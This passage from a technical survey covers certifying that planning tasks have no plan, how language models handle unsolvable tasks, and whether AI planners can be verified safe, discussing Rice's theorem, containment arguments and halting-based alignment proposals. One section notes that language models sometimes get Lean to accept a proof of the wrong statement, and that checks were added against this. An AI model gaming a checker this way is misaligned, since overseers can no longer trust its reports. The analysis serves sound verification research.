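This certificate is much shorter than a list of states. Two of the seven facts must be false and the other five can have any value, so it covers 2⁵ = 32 states, of which only six are reachable. Including the other 26 does not invalidate the certificate, even though some are impossible, such as those with the robot in two rooms at once. If the building had a thousand more parcels, there would be far too many reachable states to list, but the same two conditions would be enough.

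A planner can find this certificate by computing which facts are unreachable even when actions delete nothing. If the goal includes one of these facts, the condition that all the unreachable facts are false describes an inductive certificate.

### How long certificates are and how long they take to check

Checking the third property one state at a time would take as long as the original search, so a checker works with a formula that describes the set. For each action, it tests whether any state that satisfies the formula leads to one that does not. This test can be very hard for arbitrary formulas, so Eriksson and colleagues use restricted formats for which it takes polynomial time. One is the binary decision diagram, a compact flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Another limits each condition to two facts, which is enough for the locked lab.

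Checking a certificate takes time polynomial in its length, but the certificate can be exponentially longer than the task. Wang and Abdulaziz note in the 2026 version of *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that this is unavoidable unless NP = PSPACE. Deciding that a task has no plan is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding that it has one, because a program can swap its two outputs without using more memory. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate that was quick to check, deciding that a task has no plan would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE.

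The same argument applies to short proofs that a plan exists, so in finite worlds neither answer has short proofs in the worst case. The asymmetry is largely practical, because the plans that planners find are usually short enough to run.

Randomness partly avoids the length problem. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time checker that can toss coins can verify any answer to a PSPACE problem by asking a much more powerful program a series of unpredictable questions. The checker would accept a false "no plan" answer only with a tiny probability. However, the powerful program may need exponential time to answer, and the exchange leaves no certificate that someone else could check later.

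### Planners that produce certificates

A search that finds no plan can produce a certificate that none exists. The search examines some states and discards others because an estimate shows that they cannot lead to the goal. The certificate consists of a small set for each examined state and an inductive certificate for each discarded state. Every action must lead from each of these sets into the same set or another one in the certificate, but no single set has to be closed under every action.

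Eriksson and colleagues extended Fast Downward, a standard planner, to produce such certificates and wrote a separate program to check them. They tested 702 unsolvable tasks, with limits of 30 minutes for the planner and four hours for the checker. Using an estimate that ignores delete effects, the planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable without producing certificates and 136 when it had to produce them, and the checker confirmed 123. With merge-and-shrink, which simplifies a task by treating groups of states as one, the numbers were 223, 191 and 155.

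These certificates are hard to combine. If two estimates need different formats, one certificate cannot use both. In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) therefore replaced the single set with a step-by-step proof about dead states, which are states that no plan passes through. A state can be dead because it is unreachable from the start or because the goal is unreachable from it. For the locked lab, let T be the set of states in which the robot or the parcel is in the lab. The proof runs as follows:

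1. No action leads into T from outside.
2. The start state is not in T, so no plan ever enters T and all its states are dead.
3. Every goal state is in T, so all goal states are dead.
4. A plan has to end in a goal state, so the task has no plan.

The checker tests basic statements against the task's actions. Every other step applies a rule from a fixed list, so the checker only has to confirm that the rule fits. Each basic statement can use whichever format suits it.

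The next table gives the results on 697 unsolvable tasks with the same time limits.

| Method | Solved without proofs | Solved with proofs | Proofs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignoring deletes | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| tracking pairs of facts | 183 | 177 | 177 |
| two estimates combined | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| learning from dead ends | 385 | 386 | 383 |

On the same tasks, the checker confirmed 125 of the older certificates for the first method and 163 for the second. Proofs for merge-and-shrink were also often much smaller than the older certificates. In one extreme case, the proof took up 60 kilobytes and the certificate more than 19 gigabytes.

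The checker at first rejected the last method's proofs in two domains. Eriksson and colleagues traced this to the planner's code, which computed a stronger estimate than the published one, so the proofs left out some of the facts that estimate relied on. Adding those facts made the proofs valid. Eriksson and Helmert's *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (2020) extended certification to a method that plans by solving logical formulas.

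A certificate that no plan exists may not help a user repair the task. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* addresses this problem separately by identifying waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through. These waypoints divide the unsolvable task into smaller problems that are easier to examine.

### Certificates for tasks that take time

For actions with durations, Wang and Abdulaziz translate the task into a network of timed automata, the machines with clocks that can represent actions in progress. Their system works in four stages:

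1. A program called a grounder replaces action schemas with individual actions.
2. An encoder translates the result into timed automata.
3. A model checker, which searches the possible runs of the automata, looks for one that reaches the goal. If there is none, it outputs a certificate.
4. A certificate checker confirms it.

Wang and Abdulaziz proved in the theorem prover Isabelle that whenever the task has a plan, the automata have a run that reaches the goal, so a certificate showing that no such run exists also shows that there is no plan. This argument doesn't require every such run to match a valid plan, and some may not, because the automata test some numeric conditions only at the start and end of an action. The system can therefore fail to certify an unsolvable task, but it cannot certify a solvable task as unsolvable.

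The code for the second and fourth stages is formally verified. Bugs in the model checker cannot cause a false "no plan", because the fourth stage would reject a bad certificate. Users still have to trust the grounder, the program that reads the task, Isabelle's core, the compiler and the hardware. The Isabelle files have about 43,000 lines. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to numbers.

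The system proved 75 of 397 benchmark tasks unsolvable, 68 of them from a single domain, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Among unverified programs given the same tasks, nuXmv proved 146 unsolvable, the better of two versions of TAMER proved 112, OPTIC proved 106 and UPPAAL proved 66.

Some of the hardest tasks look easy to a person. In one, an agent with one free hand has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of one match. The match burns for five seconds and each fuse takes two seconds to mend, so the agent can't mend all three. No program proved more than three of the nine tasks in this domain unsolvable, because the programs explore the different orders of mending instead of adding up the times.

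Other kinds of solver share the weakness of an unverified grounder. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, point out that a certificate covers only the input the solver received, which may not match what the user wrote. The grounder they built for logical problems over finite domains outputs a proof of its translation. Checking this proof takes at most a small multiple of the grounding time.

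### Why no certificate system covers every unsolvable task

Inductive certificates also work in infinite worlds. For example, a counter program loops through three lines, which lower a, raise b and raise a. It starts on line 1 with a = 2. The following set certifies that it never halts: line 1 with a = 2, line 2 with a = 1, and line 3 with a = 1, each with any value of b. Each action leads from one of these cases to the next, and none of the cases includes the halting state.

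Where plan existence is semi-decidable but not decidable, however, some unsolvable tasks must lack a certificate. Let a certificate system be a program V that takes a task and a finite text and always halts, either accepting or rejecting the text. V is sound if it accepts texts only for unsolvable tasks, and complete if it accepts at least one text for every unsolvable task. For such a class of tasks, V cannot be both sound and complete. If it were, a program could decide plan existence by alternating between searching for a plan and searching all finite texts for one that V accepts. Every task would have either a plan or an accepted text, but not both, so the program would always halt with the right answer, which is impossible for an undecidable class.

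Every sound system misses infinitely many unsolvable tasks. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of them to V, and the extended system would be complete. Even very powerful systems have this limit. For example, a checker could accept any correct proof in the set theory ZF that a task has no plan, which would cover nearly everything that ordinary mathematics can establish. If ZF is consistent, this checker still misses the task built from the 215-state Turing machine.

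A short description of an inductive set can serve as a certificate only if a program can check all three properties from it. Every unsolvable task has an inductive set, the set of reachable states, and a short text can describe it, for example as "all states that this program reaches". But checking that this set excludes the goal means solving the original problem.

If V tosses coins but always halts and gives the right verdict on each text with probability above ½, a deterministic program can replace it.

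### Language models on tasks without a plan

Large language models can write plans without running a search algorithm, but early ones often produced plans for unsolvable tasks. *LLM+AL* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra gave plans for three unsolvable variants of a river-crossing puzzle. In a test with stackable blocks, OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, recognised 27% of the unsolvable tasks as unsolvable.

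A test of models must include both tasks known to be solvable and tasks known to be unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks written in plain language, each with a hidden formal version. Ten were made unsolvable by a small change, such as removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower of blocks that forms a circle. The models could output a plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE", and VAL checked the plans.

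The four models tested, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were already old and lacked the long reasoning training of later models. They recognised unsolvability in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%). More than half of the successes without step-by-step interaction came from one task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball. The models wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. Their "unsolvable" verdicts were therefore right 32 times out of 33, but they hardly ever gave one.

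Newer models do much better on related puzzles. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made unsolvable mazes by blocking a junction that every route passes through, then confirmed with an exhaustive search that no route remained. In other puzzles, the task was to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of solvable puzzles that the model solved, and the second is the percentage of unsolvable puzzles that it recognised as unsolvable.

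| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy maze | 100 / 99 | 95 / 100 | 99 / 95 |
| hard maze | 98 / 98 | 86 / 94 | 96 / 91 |
| route through every point | 84 / 96 | 50 / 86 | 100 / 90 |
| the same, returning to the start | 84 / 94 | 8 / 82 | 100 / 98 |

Scores on both unsolvable and solvable cases are needed, because a program that always outputs "unsolvable" would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. On the hard mazes, DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 98 of 100 unsolvable cases and failed on only two solvable ones, so at least 98% of its "unsolvable" answers were right. On the round trips, GPT-5.1 recognised 41 of 50 unsolvable cases but solved only 4 of 48 solvable ones. If it wrongly called the other 44 unsolvable, fewer than half of its "unsolvable" answers were right. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, recognised 86% of the unsolvable easy mazes but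 solved none of the solvable ones.

Training can improve both numbers. Peng and colleagues rewarded a larger model, Qwen3-4B, for correct solutions and for recognising unsolvable puzzles, and penalised it for calling solvable ones unsolvable. Across all their problems, including mathematics questions, recognition of unsolvable problems rose from 39% to 88%, and the share of solvable problems solved rose from 43% to 69%. When the training data contained no unsolvable problems, models trained with the same penalty no longer declined to answer any problem.

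These puzzles are small, and all of the models now have stronger successors. The results show that language models don't inevitably invent plans for unsolvable tasks, but they don't give an error rate for the large tasks used in planning competitions.

### What a validator changes

An external validator completely removes one of the two kinds of error, accepting an invalid plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks based on a planning competition and discarded every plan that the validator VAL rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 within 30 minutes per task. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, and because VAL checked it, a user can accept it without trusting the model.

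A task may still be solvable even if every plan a model proposes for it fails validation. In a planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 tasks and the conventional planner solved 31, so at least 15 of the tasks that the model failed to solve have plans.

A language model is a much weaker checker than a formal validator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a second call to the same model review each proposed action, which left the number of impossible actions almost unchanged. With this reviewer, none of the four models recognised any of the ten unsolvable tasks, whereas without it they did so in 5 of 40 attempts. A formal validator could block every impossible action before the agent takes it, but the researchers did not test whether agents would then find a valid plan or recognise that none exists.

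An evaluation could validate a "no plan" answer by requiring a certificate. The model could propose a set of states, such as those in which neither the robot nor the parcel is in the lab, and a checker could test whether the set has the three properties without trusting the model. None of these three evaluations required a certificate.

Certificates give less protection when a language model writes the formal task. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a missing object or an incomplete start state can make a task unsolvable. If a model translates the delivery task and forgets to write that the parcel is in the office, the robot can never pick it up in the formal task. A planner can then produce a valid certificate that no plan exists, although the real robot could deliver the parcel in five steps.

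## Verifying the planner itself

A validator or certificate checker tests one answer to one task, so it gives no information about the planner's next answer. A hospital installing a delivery robot may want a guarantee in advance for every task the robot could receive. It might want to know that every plan the planner outputs is valid, that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists, or that no plan sends the robot into an operating theatre. Testing can refute such a guarantee but cannot prove it, because there are infinitely many possible tasks. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, but no algorithm can decide for every planner whether such a guarantee holds.

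### Rice's theorem

A property of behaviour depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them. For example, "every plan it outputs is valid" is a property of behaviour, but "it has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not, and can be checked by counting. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that for every non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, a reduction from the halting problem:

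1. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that E lacks the property. If E has it, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other by swapping its outputs.
2. Because the property is non-trivial, some program G has it.
3. Given any program p and input x, write a new program N. On input y, N first runs p on x and ignores the result. If p halts, N then runs G on y.
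4. If p halts on x, N behaves exactly like G and has the property. If p runs forever, N behaves exactly like E and lacks it.
5. An algorithm that decided the property could therefore decide whether p halts on x, by examining the text of N. No algorithm can do this for every p and x.

The same construction works for a planner. Suppose a plan is harmful if it includes the action "unlock the medicine store". For any program p and input x, we can write a planner that, whatever task it receives, runs p on x and then outputs a plan with that action. The planner is harmful if p halts on x and harmless if p runs forever, because then it never outputs anything. If p is the 215-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in the set theory ZF, the planner is harmless exactly when ZF is consistent. In that case, ZF cannot prove that the planner is harmless.

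If a program can recognise harmful plans, it can eventually identify every harmful planner by running the planner on more and more inputs for more and more steps until a harmful plan appears. Harmfulness is therefore semi-decidable but not decidable, which means that harmlessness is not semi-decidable. As with tasks that have no plan, no system of mechanically checkable proofs can certify every harmless planner.

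### The argument that AI planners cannot be verified

Several researchers have used these results to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI systems. For planners, the argument is as follows:

1. An advanced AI planner can run any program.
2. Harmlessness is a non-trivial property of behaviour.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides such a property for all programs.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can verify that an advanced AI planner is harmless.

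*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) gives an early undecidability result. Its "harming problem" is to decide whether running a program R on an input D will harm people. The program HaltHarm runs a given Turing machine on a given input and then carries out a harmful procedure. It does harm exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided the harming problem would also decide the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine, can receive input as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful operation available.

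Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, also give a self-referential version. They suppose that a verifier V can tell whether any AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given judge function. They build a model that contains V and runs it on the model's own code. V is wrong either way, because the model produces an output that the judge rejects if V outputs "aligned", and only outputs that the judge accepts if V outputs "misaligned".

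Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and conclude that misalignment is inevitable. This does not follow from undecidability. No algorithm can decide for every planner whether it will ever unlock the medicine store, but a one-line proof shows that a planner that outputs the empty plan for every task never will. Their experiments used ten ethical debates between language models to measure how agents influence each other's opinions, and do not test the mathematical claim.

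In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) draws a more limited conclusion from similar results. Großmann argues that no general procedure can certify alignment across open-ended conditions, but accepts that the results concern worst cases and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

### Running any program is different from acting on its result

Choosing a single design does not always avoid undecidability. HaltHarm is one program, yet no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it will do harm on that input. But it is easy to see that HaltHarm does harm on some inputs, because some Turing machines halt. A designer who wants a harmless planner can therefore reject HaltHarm without predicting what it will do on each input.

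A planner that can run any program may be unable to output certain plans. Suppose it runs whatever program a user supplies, then passes the resulting plan through a short filter that blocks every plan containing "unlock the medicine store" and outputs the rest. Whether the planner will output anything on a given input is still undecidable, but it is easy to prove that it never outputs that action. This only requires checking the filter and confirming that plans cannot bypass it.

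A proof about the filter requires no simulation, although Alfonseca and colleagues assume that predicting harm requires simulating the program. They reject formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, and they argue that a system designed to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. But the filter restricts only outputs, not what the planner can compute. Listing forbidden actions is still much harder for a system that gives medical or economic advice than for a delivery robot.

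They also use five-state Turing machines to illustrate how hard prediction is. When they wrote in 2016, about 40 of these machines had not been proved to run forever, but the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value has since settled all of them.

### What counts as behaviour

Rice's theorem concerns a program's inputs and outputs, but whether a plan causes harm depends on the circumstances in which it is carried out. The plan "move the trolley to the corridor" is harmless in an empty building but may be harmful during a fire. To apply either Rice's theorem or a verifier, someone has to state precisely which outputs are unacceptable for which inputs. If that statement omits a danger, a correct proof that the planner satisfies it doesn't show that the planner avoids that danger.

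The text of a program can also guarantee something about its behaviour. A verifier could accept a planner only if every instruction that sends a plan to the robot comes directly after a call to the filter. In a suitably simple programming language, a program can check the text for this condition. The check rejects some planners that are safe for other reasons, but every planner that passes is safe in the stated sense.

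### Verifiers that can output "unknown"

A verifier is sound if every "safe" or "unsafe" answer it gives is correct, and complete if it always gives one of these answers. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs, but it allows a sound one that sometimes outputs "unknown". Gumbau Mezquita presents the choice as a trilemma, since no verifier for sufficiently general systems can be sound, complete and fast at once.

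A verifier that always outputs "unknown" is sound but useless. A sound verifier's value depends on whether it gives a definite answer for the systems people want to use. When it doesn't, designers can rewrite the planner until the verifier accepts it, just as programmers rewrite code until it compiles.

The general method is to write the planner and its proof together. This is much harder for a learned system. Lance Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that programmers usually know how their well-designed programs work, despite Rice's theorem, whereas nobody understands how neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a score and does not produce reasons why the network will always behave well.

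One response is to learn the proof as well. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that trains a second neural network as a certificate for a controller. Training uses samples of the system's behaviour, but a logical solver then checks that the certificate meets its conditions for every state in a mathematical model of the system. The method can also generate the controller during this process. The proof depends on an accurate model, which is realistic for a machine with known dynamics but not for a planner that advises people on arbitrary subjects.

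### Physical computers are finite

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states, and a deterministic program that revisits a state without receiving new input repeats itself forever. Such a program can therefore be checked on one input by running it for 2ᴹ steps and inspecting everything it outputs.

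Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, but the main obstacle is time rather than memory. If a program uses M bits of memory, a checker needs M bits to imitate it, about M more to count its steps, and room to go through the possible inputs one by one. With one megabit of memory, a tiny amount by current standards, the check could take 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰.

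The self-referential argument is also weaker when computers are finite. The adversarial model has to contain the verifier, so it must be at least as large. A large verifier can therefore be right about every small planner. But if the guarantee has to cover hardware of every possible size, the problem is undecidable again. Gumbau Mezquita shows this using Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

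### Building only systems that halt

In response to undecidability, Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components known to be safe, using only operations that preserve safety, and requiring every system to halt. An ordinary neural network already halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations. If its input has L bits, one can in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but for a prompt of 100 characters with 8 bits each, there are more than 10²⁴⁰.

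One suggestion for practical use is to run the judge function on each output and, if the judge rejects it, return a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output the system returns satisfies the judge, provided that the network and the judge both halt. The default can make the system less useful, and it may not be safe in every situation. For example, "stop moving" is a poor default for a robot halfway across a road.

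Putting a network in a loop can remove the guarantee that it halts. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a token that marks the end. That might never happen, so developers set a maximum number of tokens. An agent adds another loop, in which it acts, reads the result and continues. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take about two weeks at 10¹⁸ steps per second.

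They also propose a penalty that grows over time, such as

U(t, s) = R(s) − α · e^(βt),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time, and α and β are positive constants. If no reward exceeds 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty is larger than any reward from step 47 onwards. Unlike the counter, this only gives the system a reason to stop. It works if the system actually maximises U, but Melo and colleagues start from the concern that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its designers specified.

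A guarantee that a planner halts is not enough to make its other properties decidable unless its inputs are also limited in length. Melo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is enough, but their example also limits input length. To see why the limit is needed, take any program p and a planner that runs p for n steps when it receives a task with n facts. If p has halted by then, the planner outputs a harmful plan. Otherwise, it outputs the empty plan. This planner halts on every task, but it is harmless exactly when p never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether every such planner is harmless would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

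A planner that halts can still cause harm. For example, it can unlock the medicine store in its first step and then stop. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that any system guaranteed to halt can also be altered so that its outputs are misaligned.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show how much difference it makes when a network receives its own output as its next input. Their networks have at most four ReLU neurons per layer, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. They ask whether some starting point in a given region leads to a point in a target region.

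| Number of times the network runs | Deciding whether it can reach the target |
|---|---|
| once | NP-complete |
| at most T, with T written as T strokes | NP-complete |
| at most T, with T written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

The network can imitate any Turing machine because a single number can store a whole tape. Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and 3 for each 1. The number lies between 1/3 and 1/2 if the first symbol is 0, and between 5/6 and 1 if the first symbol is 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function read the first symbol exactly. One of the network's four numbers permanently records whether the machine has ever read an invalid digit, so starting points that don't represent a tape cannot produce false results.

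Restricting a network's width therefore does not make it easy to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks of width three. But the undecidable case requires numbers with unlimited precision, like the water levels that serve as counters in a hybrid system. If each of the four numbers has 32 bits, the looping network has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so the question is decidable, but checking every state would take far too long.

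### Systems that change themselves

A proof about a planner may no longer apply after the planner changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for suitable properties and rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if a system's behaviour eventually stops changing, but the theorem doesn't imply this. For example, version t of a planner could output a plan of t "wait" actions. Every version would behave differently from the last, but if waiting is harmless, they are all harmless, and a single short proof covers them all. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every self-modifying program, but particular programs can still be proved safe.

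One way to use this is proof-carrying code, in which a system may make a change only if it supplies a proof that the change is safe. The checker rejects some safe changes because their proofs are too long or nobody has found them. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising an advanced system requires another system that is just as general, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on. A proof checker is an exception, because it can be a small fixed program even if the system that finds the proofs is extremely complex.

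### Planners with machine-checked proofs

Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify the central part of a planner. Their program translates a task and a length limit h into a logical formula, then translates any solution of the formula back into a plan. They proved two main facts for every task the program accepts:

- **Soundness:** if the program turns a solution into a plan, the plan is valid.
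- **Completeness:** if the task has a plan with at most h actions, the formula has a solution.

A plan validator cannot provide the second guarantee, because that guarantee concerns plans the planner failed to find. Concluding that a task has no plan of any length also requires a proven upper limit on the length of its shortest plan and a verified solver for the formula. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that verified programs already existed for both, so theirs was the last component needed for a fully verified planner.

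The program has about 1,200 lines and its proof about 17,500. Abdulaziz and Kurz compared it with Madagascar, an established planner that uses a similar translation, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The results varied greatly between domains. In a rover domain, the solver found solutions for 233 of the verified program's formulas and 270 of Madagascar's. In a transport domain, the numbers were 2 and 78. The verified program often ran out of memory because it built the whole formula before writing any of it out.

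The comparison also exposed errors in Madagascar. For at least 24 tasks, its formula had no solution even though a plan within the limit existed, so Madagascar would have wrongly reported that none existed. Testing the plans it output would not have revealed these errors.

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* extends this kind of work to actions with random effects. Its algorithm, verified in Isabelle (2024), computes approximately optimal policies for tasks in which the agent always sees the state. The researchers left its linear programming solver unverified and instead verified a program that checks a certificate for each of the solver's answers, much as Wang and Abdulaziz did for their model checker.

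Language models have since made it much easier to produce a planner and its proof together. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write planners in Lean that each solve every valid task in one domain. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. The strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. The procedure has four main steps:

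1. A conventional program translates the domain's actions into Lean.
2. The language model writes a planner, starting from a strategy in pseudocode.
3. Lean checks the code, and the validator VAL tests the planner's output on sample tasks. The model corrects any errors.
4. The model writes a proof that, for every valid task, the planner's output is a plan that reaches the goal. Lean checks the proof and returns any errors to the model.

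This produced a planner with a complete proof for 12 of 13 domains, and each proof covers infinitely many tasks. Earlier systems had written planners that solved every test task, but people had to check by hand whether they would also solve all the others.

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a proof without proving the intended statement, so Stein and colleagues added several checks. Their system rejects code that changes how Lean reads later code, confirms that the theorem has exactly the required wording, and allows only standard axioms. It then rebuilds everything from scratch and runs a separate checker.

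Users have to trust the description of valid tasks, but not the language model. In the spanner domain, the description requires at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops, so the proof does not cover a task with too few spanners. All the domains were restricted to solvable tasks, so these planners are not designed to recognise that no plan exists.

The 12 planners are counterexamples to the claim that nobody can verify a planner on all its inputs. However, they are small programs with clear strategies, and the proofs don't show how GPT-5.6-Sol would behave if it planned by itself.

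### Neural policies

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's next action from its current observation. A typical safety property is that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. A verifier has to prove this for every reading in a continuous range.

Many verifiers calculate bounds on each neuron's output and split the range when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two hidden neurons, which output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network adds their outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

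1. Over the whole range, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that the sum is at most 2.
2. It divides the range at 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1.
3. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and again the sum is at most 1. This completes the proof.

Each neuron can require a division like this. ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 hidden neurons per network, which could lead to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, tight limits eliminate most of them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, report that verifiers perform similarly on a property of ACAS Xu but differ much more on policies for other control tasks. The best verifiers combine tight limits with efficient ways to divide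 the range.

A harder problem is to find all the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. The following results are for an aircraft collision-avoidance network (VCAS), a cart that balances a pole, a simulated lunar lander, and an aircraft that rejoins a formation.

| Policy | Method | Unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
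| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| cart and pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| cart and pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| formation flight | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| formation flight | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, leaving about a tenth of the unsafe region uncovered made the search roughly 500 times faster with PREMAP and 21,000 times faster with RF-ProVe. The faster search is useful for finding and correcting faults, but it does not prove that the rest of the range is safe.

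Most of these tools check a single decision. A policy can satisfy a limit at every step and still cause an accident, for example if a car drifts one centimetre left at each of 300 steps. Proving safety over time requires a model of how the world responds to each action. Some methods prove that the system never leaves a set of safe states, as an inductive certificate does for a planning task. Marzari and colleagues note that there are no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification and that running time is the main limitation.

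Policies with memory are harder still to verify, because their next action depends on everything they have observed. Checking every possible content of their memory includes many that can never occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise memory contents that real histories can produce, then estimates how often the policy violates a property. Sampling memory contents uniformly gave much higher violation rates, mostly from situations that could not arise. Because the method only estimates the violation rate, it cannot show that violations never happen.

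Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as an open problem. Many verifiers rely on the network being piecewise linear, which transformers are not, and transformers also take inputs of varying length. Großmann cites a result that verifying even simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. For planners based on language models, it is currently more practical to check each plan, or to have the model write a conventional planner and prove that planner correct, as Stein and colleagues did.

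### Planners that toss coins

One can treat a randomised planner as a deterministic program with a second input, its series of coin tosses. A proof that the planner never outputs an invalid plan must cover every series of tosses. Such a proof is often easy, because the planner can test each plan before outputting it. Chance then affects only whether the planner finds a plan and how long it takes.

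Other guarantees have to include probabilities, and they hold only for a stated class of tasks. For example, suppose a motion planner for a point robot in a unit square grows a random tree, stops after 54,000 samples, and outputs "no path" if it has not found one. By the earlier calculation, one could prove the following:

- **Valid paths:** every path it outputs is free of collisions, on every task.
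- **Running time:** it always stops after at most 54,000 samples.
- **Error:** if there is a path of length 1 with clearance 0.1 and a large enough goal region, it wrongly outputs "no path" with probability at most about 1%.

The error bound applies to each such task separately, with the probability taken over the planner's random choices. It does not cover tasks whose only path is narrower.

Testing gives a weaker guarantee. If a planner makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on tasks chosen in the same way is below about 0.3%. The planner may still fail every time on a rare type of task that the test did not include.

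For planners without a fixed limit, a proof about running time needs a lower bound on the chance of success. If each round finds a plan with probability at least 0.01, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the expected number of rounds is at most 100, and the chance of failing 459 times in a row is below 1%. No algorithm can decide for every randomised program whether its expected running time is finite, but a planner's designer can prove a lower bound on its chance of success for a particular class of tasks.

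These proofs also assume that the coin tosses are fair and independent. Three independent runs reduce an error probability of 1% to one in a million. But if all three start their random number generator from the same seed, they make the same choices, and the error probability remains 1%.
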